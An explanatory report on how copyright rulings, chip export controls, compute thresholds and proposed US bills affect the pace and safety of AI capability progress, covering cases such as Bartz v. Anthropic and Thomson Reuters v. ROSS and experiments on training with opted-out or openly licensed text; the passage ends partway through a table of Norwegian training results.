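# How legal restrictions on AI development affect the pace and safety of capability progress

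## What can a law restrict in AI development?

Legal restrictions on AI development limit what companies may use to build AI models, how large those models may be, or what companies may do with them afterwards. Some, most clearly copyright, come from statutes much older than modern AI. Others apply specifically to AI, such as export controls on advanced chips, duties that attach to very large models, and proposed compulsory audits. Evidence that such rules slow the technology would not by itself show that they make anyone safer.

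Much AI legislation has little to do with the pace or safety of capability progress. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decision systems. A ban on deceptive election videos, for example, hardly affects how capable or safe the next model is. The laws that could affect this restrict what developers need to build better models.

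### What goes into a better model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example; IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates its launch to 17 November 2026. Capability progress is growth in what the best models can do.

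Pretraining, the first long stage of training, uses text, most of it from the internet. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) estimates that a leading model trains on around 15 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of a word) and cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens for all the text in the world. Pretraining also uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually written as a power of ten. A model's prediction error falls so regularly as data and compute grow that developers can roughly forecast the result before paying for the training. But there is a best ratio of data to compute, and Caputo explains that adding more of one to make up for a shortage of the other brings smaller and smaller gains. A law that took away a large part of the text would therefore also reduce how much developers gain from their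 compute.

Algorithmic progress, the third input, means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute or data. Its gains multiply with those from hardware, and researchers call the product "effective compute", the number of operations a developer would have needed to get the same model using an earlier year's methods. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations this year. Next year it uses four times as many, and better methods make each operation as effective as three were before. Measured against this year's methods, effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times, to 1.2 × 10²⁷.

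Now suppose a law had frozen the size of training runs at 10²⁶ operations. Better methods alone would still triple effective compute each year, so the developer would reach the twelvefold gain after about two years and three months instead of one year. In this example, the freeze slows growth by a bit more than half. A law that limited the chips themselves could slow it further, because researchers also use those chips to run experiments on new methods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates how much real progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods by statistically comparing the rise in capability with the compute used to train successive frontier models.

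The last input comes from the use of models. Developers spend the revenue from customers on chips and learn from customers' requests where a model fails. Developers also use their own models, which has lately become important. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

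Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* relays a best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. This figure should be treated with some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, METR says the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the finding covers only tasks that are easy to measure. If the figure is even roughly right, it matters for lawmakers, because Anthropic has never released the models behind the speed-up and a rule that covered only public release would not apply to them.

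### Which laws act on which input

Curl and Rozenshtein follow the supply chain from chip makers and cloud providers through data suppliers and model developers to users, and treat each as a separate point where the law can act. They note that interventions further upstream are less targeted. The same chips can serve many purposes, so a limit on them affects a hospital's research as well as a chatbot. The table gives examples for each input. For the US federal bills, it relies on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey dated 18 November.

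| Input | Law or bill | What it restricts or requires | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | US Copyright Act | Copying of protected works without permission, unless the exception for fair use applies | In force; courts are working out what it means for AI training | Section 107 of the Act |
| Data | Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Collection of face scans and similar data without consent | In force; one of several state laws behind a $50 million settlement by Clearview AI, a facial recognition company | Curl and Rozenshtein |
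| Compute | US export controls on advanced chips | Sales of chips and chip-design tools to China, among others | First rules in 2022, revised since; Congress may add limits before the new members take their seats | Caputo; Crowell & Moring |
| Compute | Ballot measures on data centres | Construction of data centres | Voters passed more than 40 in the midterm elections | Crowell & Moring |
| Compute | Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Would change federal permitting and shield electricity customers from data centres' costs | Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it; final vote to come | Crowell & Moring |
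| Model size | EU AI Act | Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reports, with a presumption that models above 10²⁵ operations qualify | Enacted; duties for general-purpose models were due to start in summer 2025 | Caputo |
| Model size | US Executive Order 14110 | Federal oversight of models above 10²⁶ operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Caputo |
| Algorithms | Human Control Over AI Act | Would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist | Planned, according to news reports | Crowell & Moring |
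| Deployment | FRONTIER Act | Would require independent audits and incident reports, and allow emergency orders against development, release or internal use | Introduced in June 2026; 11 co-sponsors | Crowell & Moring |
| Development as a whole | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both houses in September 2026 | Crowell & Moring |

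The thresholds in the European act and the revoked American order are not compute caps, which are legal ceilings on the operations or hardware that may go into a model. Under the European act, a developer that crosses 10²⁵ operations may continue but takes on duties. No measure in the table that is now in force forbids a company to train a model above a given size. The bills that come closest to a prohibition are all still proposals. Any that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again with one party controlling Congress and the other holding the White House.

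Existing law restricts algorithms less than any other input to AI development. Regulators focused on compute because, as Caputo argues, it is scarce and only a few large companies can afford it in quantity, which makes it possible to monitor who is using it and for what. A better training method, by contrast, can be a page of mathematics. A company can move it between two of its offices without an export licence, and an inspector would have trouble recognising it. The planned bill on self-improving models aims to address algorithmic progress indirectly, by regulating models' capabilities.

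### The current pace

To tell whether any of these laws slows progress, we need to estimate how fast AI would improve without them, or at least know how fast it is improving now. The most convenient measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. In another analysis, which dated the speed-up to April 2024, Epoch AI estimated about 8 points a year before then and 15 after, which is close enough to 14 for most purposes.

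The newer estimate uses data up to 1 September 2026 and is based on 13 models, each the best on the day of its release. Extending the trend line to mid-November gives a predicted score of about 168 for the next record-holder, with a 90% interval from roughly 165 to 174. If a law lowered that score by three points, or about eleven weeks of progress at the current pace, the effect would be hard to detect because the score would still be within the range Epoch expects without the law.

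Index points also have no meaning outside the index, while METR's alternative measures tasks in a familiar unit, the time a human expert needs to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months.

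Time horizons are hard to measure for the most capable models, which matter most for the law. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a doubling time that combines the two is a rough guide at best.

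METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports both the rapid improvement and a growing difficulty in measuring it. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies. He also argues that OpenAI's horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. His case includes little or nothing from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, but it is still a good reason to treat 14 points a year as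 the pace on tasks that a computer can mark, and to expect slower progress on messier work.

### Level, rate and direction

People who say that a law "slows AI" may mean different things. One is that it lowers the level of capability without changing the yearly gain. Suppose a court order makes developers discard some of their training text, and every later model scores 7 points lower than it would have, but scores still rise 14 points a year. Progress is then six months late, and the delay is still six months a decade later.

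A slower rate of progress, by contrast, creates a gap that keeps growing. If a shortage of chips cut the yearly gain from 14 points to 7, developers would be 7 points behind after one year and 21 points behind after three, which is a year and a half of progress at the old pace. After one year, the court order and the chip shortage would look the same on the index, and only later readings would distinguish them. Judging a restriction soon after it begins is therefore risky, and a single disappointing model is even weaker evidence. The effects in both examples are invented, but the yearly gain of 14 points is Epoch's figure.

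A law can also change the direction of research by leaving developers to improve their models in ways it doesn't restrict. Caputo identified this risk for compute thresholds early in 2025, when reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller returns and companies were turning to reasoning. A reasoning model gets part of its ability from the computation it does while answering. The European act counts the "cumulative compute" used for training, a phrase that has to be stretched quite far to include that computation. Caputo's forecast that pretraining might have reached its limit is more doubtful than his legal point that a threshold tied to one method becomes less effective when capability comes from another. The legal point holds whether or not larger pretraining runs still bring substantial gains.

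Legal pressure could cause a similar turn, though it did not cause that one. If text became expensive, developers might put more money into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards its successes. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The index might then show no slowdown, while models grew stronger in programming but weaker than they would otherwise have been in subjects that depend on wide reading. Such a change could easily affect safety, for better or worse, more than a few months' delay would.

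### Does a limit buy time or store up a jump?

The main dispute is over what happens to the progress that a restriction prevents. Supporters of restrictions say the delay gives researchers time to test models and governments time to prepare. Critics reply that developers keep gathering chips, data and ideas while the restriction lasts, then use them all at once when it ends. This stored-up capability is usually called overhang.

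The invented numbers from earlier show how both could be right. If a law held training runs at 10²⁶ operations for two years while methods kept improving threefold each year, effective compute would reach 9 × 10²⁶. Without the law, it would have reached 1.44 × 10²⁸, sixteen times higher. If companies kept buying chips throughout, the first training run after repeal could close the whole gap, adding two years of hardware growth at once. If the law had prevented the chips from being made, progress would resume from the lower point. The size of any jump after repeal therefore depends heavily on what developers can accumulate while a restriction is in force, and a cap on the size of a single training run lets them accumulate much more than a limit on chips does.

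## What has copyright law required of AI developers?

Courts have examined text more closely than any other input to AI development. Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work. To train a model on a book, a developer downloads or scans it, makes a working copy for the training set, makes another copy with the headers and page numbers removed, and converts the result into tokens, which it copies many more times during training. Each copy infringes unless the owner agreed to it or an exception applies. In the United States, the relevant exception is fair use.

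Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges mostly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and doesn't simply replace the original.
2. The nature of the work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the copier took, compared with what the purpose required.
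4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Courts have no formula for combining the factors, and the copier has to prove the defence. In the AI cases so far, most of the argument has been about purpose and market harm.

### Training on books and keeping them

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, describes how a frontier developer gets its text in more detail than any other ruling. Three authors had sued Anthropic in the US District Court for the Northern District of California over its use of their books. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. In 2024 it began buying print books in bulk, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned files in a central library, which it meant to keep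 forever, and its engineers copied selections from it to train models.

Alsup judged each use separately. He found training to be fair use, comparing it to a person who reads widely and then writes something new. He also stressed that the authors had not accused Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, of giving users copies of their text. Scanning the purchased books was fair for the narrower reason that each file replaced a paper copy Anthropic already owned. But building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair, and buying the same titles later did not cancel the infringement.

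Alsup left the authors free to bring a new case if Claude ever produced infringing text. He did not rule on copies that engineers made from the library for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them. He also doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy only for training and deleted it immediately afterwards, but he did not need to decide that.

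The ruling bears directly on pace because Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, or any books, by spending more on staff writers, on engineers to improve poor examples of writing, and on electricity for extra training. If so, the books saved Anthropic money but were not indispensable. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, so Alsup had to read the disputed evidence in the authors' favour. Measuring how much worse a model performs without such text requires experiments.

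### Which harms to the market count?

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria (2025) of the same court also ruled for a developer, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, but suggested how future plaintiffs might win. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over Llama, its family of language models. Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative. He thought, however, that the authors had missed their best argument, which he called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels might help people produce thousands of new ones cheaply enough to depress human authors' sales, even if no new novel copied a sentence from an old one.

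Alsup had dismissed a similar complaint by saying that authors could equally object to schools that teach children to write well. Chhabria found the comparison poor, since no schoolchild can produce competing books on the scale that an AI model can. The economics seem to favour Chhabria, but whether copyright should protect authors from competing works that copy nothing of theirs is a separate question, and Alsup's answer to it is respectable. Meta still won, because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. Publishers Weekly quotes Chhabria's warning that the ruling shows only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that he expected companies would generally have to pay for such copying. The claims that Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries were still undecided, according to McDonald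 Hopkins' *Meta wins narrow fair use battle on behalf of AI developers*.

Authors can also claim a more direct loss, the fee that a developer would have paid for a licence to train on their work. Both California judges refused to count it. Chhabria reasoned that the argument is circular, because authors lose a fee only if the law entitles them to charge one, which is what the fair-use case has to decide.

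The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, has since counted a loss of this kind in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Judge Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from published court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a legal question with passages graded from great to irrelevant. Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Anyone may copy a court opinion, but Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes. The court upheld judgment against ROSS over 2,243 headnotes. ROSS had advertised itself as a substitute for Westlaw and had used Westlaw's material for much the same purpose.

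The court in *ROSS* counted harm to a developing market for headnotes as AI training data, even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to anyone for that purpose. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the two California rulings. It suggests reading them together to mean that lost licensing fees may be irrelevant if a court finds the training transformative, but may decide the case if it doesn't.

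| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: scanning bought books | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: training | *ROSS*: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For fair use | For | Against | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against | Against | For |
| Amount taken | For | For | Against | For | Against |
| Market harm | For | Neutral | Against | For, for lack of evidence | Against |
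| Outcome | Fair | Fair | Not fair | Fair | Not fair |

*ROSS* is the only appellate ruling of the three, but it has little bearing on chatbots. The search engine returned existing passages and could not write anything new, and the court distinguished it from generative models on that basis in a footnote. The court's treatment of convenience could matter more. According to National Law Review, ROSS could have worked from the free court opinions but chose the headnotes because they were easier to use, and the court did not accept that as a justification. Applied to a chatbot, that reasoning would make Alsup's finding that Anthropic could have managed without the books quite damaging. But the Third Circuit saw almost no new purpose in ROSS's use, so other courts may not extend its reasoning that far. On 2 December 2026 the court refused to rehear the appeal (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear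 Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). The case returns to Delaware for a trial on damages and the remaining issues.

### The cases against OpenAI

A ruling on chatbots could come next from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling 12 consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The best known is the one *The New York Times* filed in 2023. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to rule that training is fair use. The US Justice Department supports that defence, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*, and news organisations have asked Stein to reject it. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for his decision in early November.

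These plaintiffs have a broader case than the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did. They object to how OpenAI acquired their articles, to the training, and to the use of the articles in answering people's questions. Stein could therefore find the training fair and still hold OpenAI liable for answers that replace the articles. Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) argues for a similar outcome, in which training is fair use but content that an AI system can replace is protected. A ruling from Stein would not bind courts in other states, and the losing side would probably appeal. The lawsuit has not stopped OpenAI, which has kept releasing models for three years.

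The appeals court above Stein's recently revived a separate suit in which two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, accuse OpenAI of removing authors' names and copyright notices from their articles. The sites want at least $2,500 for each violation and the removal of their material from training sets (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The court did not decide whether training is lawful.

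### Opt-outs and song lyrics in Europe

The European Union has no general fair-use defence. Instead, a 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer), unless the owner has reserved that right. Website owners reserve it with an opt-out, a machine-readable request that developers not collect their content for AI training.

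Article 53 of the EU AI Act adds two copyright duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting opt-outs, and they must publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duties began in August 2025 for new models, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It excuses open-source developers from some paperwork but not from these duties.

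Neither duty forbids training a model. A developer that respects opt-outs must leave out some text or negotiate to use it. The summary mainly helps copyright owners identify which developers they might sue.

A German court has been stricter. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It held that the lyrics were present in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that storing them there counted as copying. The court said the mining exception covers copies a developer makes to analyse text, but not a lasting copy inside the finished model. It ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information about its use of the lyrics and to pay damages. OpenAI could appeal.

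The Munich court and Alsup disagree about whether filtering a model's output is enough when the model has memorised protected text. Alsup assumed, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic's models had memorised books almost word for word. He still found the training fair, partly because filters kept the text from reaching users, so under his approach a developer can solve the problem with a good filter. Under the Munich approach, the model itself contains an infringing copy even if no user ever sees it. An English court had taken a different view of an image model a week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Removing the nine songs from an existing model is much harder than leaving them out of the next training set, because methods for making a model forget particular text are unreliable and the safe alternative is to train it again.

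### What can a court order?

The remedy a court orders for copyright infringement affects the pace of AI development more than the finding of infringement does. Damages are the mildest remedy because the developer keeps its model and can continue training, though it loses money it might have spent on chips or salaries. In the United States, owners who registered their copyright in time can ask for statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

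A duty to license would affect every future model, and its effect would depend on how hard it is to find and pay the owners. Anthropic told Alsup that the cost of reaching agreements would exceed the benefit, so it would either stop dealing with owners or stop developing the technology. Alsup thought the evidence could support either Anthropic or the authors. Some of the evidence in his order makes Anthropic's claim look exaggerated, at least for books. In spring 2024, Anthropic's head of book acquisition emailed major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse, while another large technology company soon signed a deal with a major publisher. Reaching the owners of millions of small websites would be much harder. A licensing duty might in effect ban training on their text, but developers could still train on everything else.

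An injunction could forbid a developer to train on certain works or to offer a model that contains them, but a copyright owner who wins a case does not automatically get one. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court patent decision that courts also apply to copyright, the owner must show, among other things, that money would not be adequate compensation. Evidence of a working market in training licences strengthens a publisher's claim of market harm under the approach in *ROSS*, but it also makes it easier for the developer to argue that a fee would be adequate compensation.

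The most severe remedy is in Section 503 of the Copyright Act, which allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them. In its complaint, *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models and training sets that contain its work. An American judge who agreed with the Munich court that a model holds copies could, in principle, order the destruction of the model itself. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models and algorithms that it had developed from users' photos. But that was a consumer-protection settlement with a small firm, and a judge would probably be much more reluctant to destroy a product with hundreds of millions of users.

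Losing a dataset would also harm a developer less than losing a model. If a court ordered a developer to delete its newest model, and training a replacement without the disputed text took four months, the delay would equal nearly 5 points of progress on Epoch's index at the current pace of 14 points a year. The developer's researchers would keep what they had learned, so it would fall behind its rivals for a while but would not necessarily improve more slowly afterwards. If the order covered only the dataset, the existing model would stay in service and the developer would lose only the time it took to gather lawful text. Injunctions and destruction orders are the only remedies that could halt work on a model, and the judges in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *ROSS* ordered neither.

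### The price of the pirated books

Anthropic settled the claims over its pirated library for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Rio Times reports a payment of about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, which implies about 500,000 works. That is far fewer than the seven million copies in the library, because many were duplicates and the settlement included only books that met conditions such as timely registration. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The settlement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025. It does not license later training or protect the company from claims over what Claude writes.

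At trial, statutory damages on 500,000 works could have ranged from $375 million, at $750 each, to $75 billion, at the maximum for wilful infringement. Anthropic paid four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. It probably settled because of the upper figure. According to Alsup's order, Claude's annual revenue was over $1 billion, and no company of that size could have paid $75 billion.

The company's growth has since made the settlement look small. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, $1.5 billion is a little over eight days of revenue. That comparison understates the burden, because annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year and isn't profit. The same sum would have been up to a year and a half of sales at the revenue given in Alsup's order. But a developer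 that expects to grow this fast has an incentive to take text first and pay for it later.

A larger claim would be harder to absorb. If the publishers suing OpenAI won $3,000 for each of the 10.8 million works they are suing over, OpenAI would owe $32.4 billion, equal to half a year of revenue at Anthropic's July rate. The actual sum could be much lower, because OpenAI may win and many of the works may not qualify for statutory damages. But an award of that size would take money that a developer might otherwise spend on computing power, which could slow its progress even if no court ordered it to stop.

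A small developer would have to pay the same price per work from less revenue. At the *Bartz* price, a start-up with sales of $20 million a year would need 75 years of revenue to pay for 500,000 works. Even 10,000 works would cost it $30 million.

That price applies to pirated books, however, and *Bartz* leaves a cheaper route, which is to buy print copies and scan them. Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books, so each lawful copy evidently cost it a tiny fraction of $3,000. If buying and scanning a book cost $10, an invented but plausible figure, 500,000 books would cost $5 million, which a serious start-up could raise. This route depends on courts continuing to treat training as fair use. If they required a licence for training itself, the Wikimedia Foundation's fear that only the largest companies could pay would become much more realistic. Buying second-hand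 books also doesn't help with text that exists only on websites.

A copyright lawsuit can have the same effect on a small company as a ban, because the cost of defending it can force the company to close before any court decides whether it broke the law. ROSS announced in December 2020, months after Thomson Reuters sued it, that it would close, and blamed the cost of the litigation. The Third Circuit's decision came almost six years later.

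Copyright has so far cost frontier developers money, but no American court has yet made one withdraw a model because of the text in its training set. The largest payment was Anthropic's, for taking books from pirate sites, which the company could have avoided by buying the books. The Munich ruling comes closest to a prohibition because its reasoning also applies to the model itself, but it concerned nine songs. A win for the publishers in New York would raise the cost, perhaps by a lot, but it would amount to a prohibition only if the court also decided that money was not a sufficient remedy.

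## How much capability would models lose without unlicensed text?

Judge Alsup accepted, for the purposes of his ruling, that Anthropic could have trained its models without the disputed books. Nobody has published a test of this on a frontier model, which would require paying for a second training run. Researchers have instead trained much smaller models that differ only in their training text and compared their scores.

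How much capability a model loses depends heavily on which rule the experiment simulates. Honouring opt-outs is a fairly weak condition, because the developer drops a website only if its owner has objected. Most web pages carry no licence, so a rule that allows only licensed text removes far more.

### Dropping the sites that opted out

Websites usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may collect their pages. The archive behind most public training sets follows that file as it stands on the day it collects a page, so a publisher that added a ban in 2024 may still have pages from 2015 in the archive. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) applied the bans of January 2025 to all of FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, old pages included, and this removed 8% of the tokens.

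They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version for 100 billion tokens and called the difference in scores the data compliance gap. Across ten general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5 and the filtered model 42.8. Removing text probably didn't improve the model. The filtered model's whole lead comes from Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where it scored 57.5 and the unfiltered model scored 52.2. Guessing would give 50. On the other nine tests, the unfiltered model is ahead by an average of 0.3 points. With only one training run per version, neither difference is strong evidence of a real effect.

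Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news sites from the filtered collection, which cut another 4% of the tokens. The model's average score was 42.6, and it did no worse on questions about politics or about facts that change over time. They attribute this to other sites republishing the news. Even after filtering, 0.27% of documents shared a 50-word passage with a *New York Times* article, compared with 0.35% before. This suggests that a publisher would gain little bargaining power by withdrawing its articles, at least if it acts alone.

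The filtered model did worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting claims altered to mislead it. The most consistent loss was in medicine. To measure it, Fan and colleagues took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised the model's score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9.

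When they repeated this with a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total, the changes were −0.4 and +0.6. On these two tests, the medical gap therefore grew with longer training, although Fan and colleagues report that the gap on their broader set of factual questions became less prominent. The medical sites also supplied about 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the news sites in the same experiment, so quantity may explain part of the result.

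### Training only on openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested the much stricter rule in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and open-source code. All of it was either in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They left out several well-known sources because people often re-upload other people's work under free licences that they have no right to grant. A licence on a whole dataset isn't enough either, because the copyright in each document stays with whoever wrote it.

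Kandpal and colleagues kept only 58 gigabytes of openly licensed text, or about 15 billion tokens, from 52 snapshots of the web. Caputo estimates that a leading model trains on 15 trillion tokens, a thousand times as many. Open licensing is more common in science than in most fields, but *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) still excluded 1,226 of 2,657 biomedical articles, or 46%, under its permissive-licence rule.

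The fairest comparison in the Common Pile work used models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on licensed text averaged 40.8 across the tests, and the one trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7. Guessing would score about 29, so the licensed model's improvement over guessing was between a fifth and a quarter smaller than the FineWeb model's, depending on how one averages the tests.

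Nearly all of the loss was on tests of common sense. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday description, the licensed model scored 39.9 and the model trained on unlicensed text scored 48.2. On MMLU, which resembles school and university exams, the licensed model was slightly ahead, by 29.5 to 29.1. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the loss arose because their collection contains too few personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sports. The collection also contains a good deal of program code, and none of these tests measure coding ability, so the comparison is a little unfair to the licensed model.

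Kandpal and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on 1 and 2 trillion tokens. They compared the Comma models with Meta's Llama models of the same size and training length, and with Qwen3 8B, a stronger and more recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The last two columns of the table are averages calculated from the individual scores they report.

| Model | Training tokens | All 11 tests | 9 tests without coding | 2 coding tests |
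|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, licensed text | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 23.9 |
| Comma, licensed text | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 42.9 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 | 81.0 |

Comma beats both Llama models on average, but only because of its coding scores. Without the two coding tests, Llama 1 leads by 1.0 point and Llama 2 by 1.5. The Llama models also date from 2023, and Comma benefited from two more years of work on training methods and data selection. The models' similar scores therefore don't show that licensed text is as good as unlicensed text.

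The comparison with Qwen3 is also confounded, because Qwen3 trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens. But a developer restricted to openly licensed text could not simply train on 36 trillion tokens. The Common Pile holds about 460 billion after filtering. To reach 1 trillion, Kandpal and colleagues repeated many of their sources six times, and to reach 2 trillion they repeated some up to 16 times. A model learns less each time a text is repeated, so they doubt that the 2-trillion-token result is the best their collection could produce.

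The supply of openly licensed text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. The project concentrated on English and discarded most of its code, but adding other languages wouldn't make up the shortfall. *The German Commons* (2025) gathers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, which is about 1% of Caputo's figure for a leading model.

### Which text is worth paying for?

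Developers can use openly licensed text for free, but they can also buy permission to use other text. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the writers of training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. The largest companies could afford that, so a requirement to license text would probably reduce their models' capability by less than the Common Pile results imply.

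The best available evidence is a Norwegian experiment whose researchers could use the National Library's digital collection, which includes almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. Norway's publishers had asked the government for compensation, so the culture ministry asked the library to find out what their material was worth. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models for the same number of steps, one on 40 billion words that excluded publishers' books and newspapers and the other on 82 billion words that included them. The model trained with the publishers' material scored 6.73% higher across 28 Norwegian tasks.

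To separate the kinds of text, they gave the first model 10,000 further training steps on one subset at a time.

| Text added | Words in the subset | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
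| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

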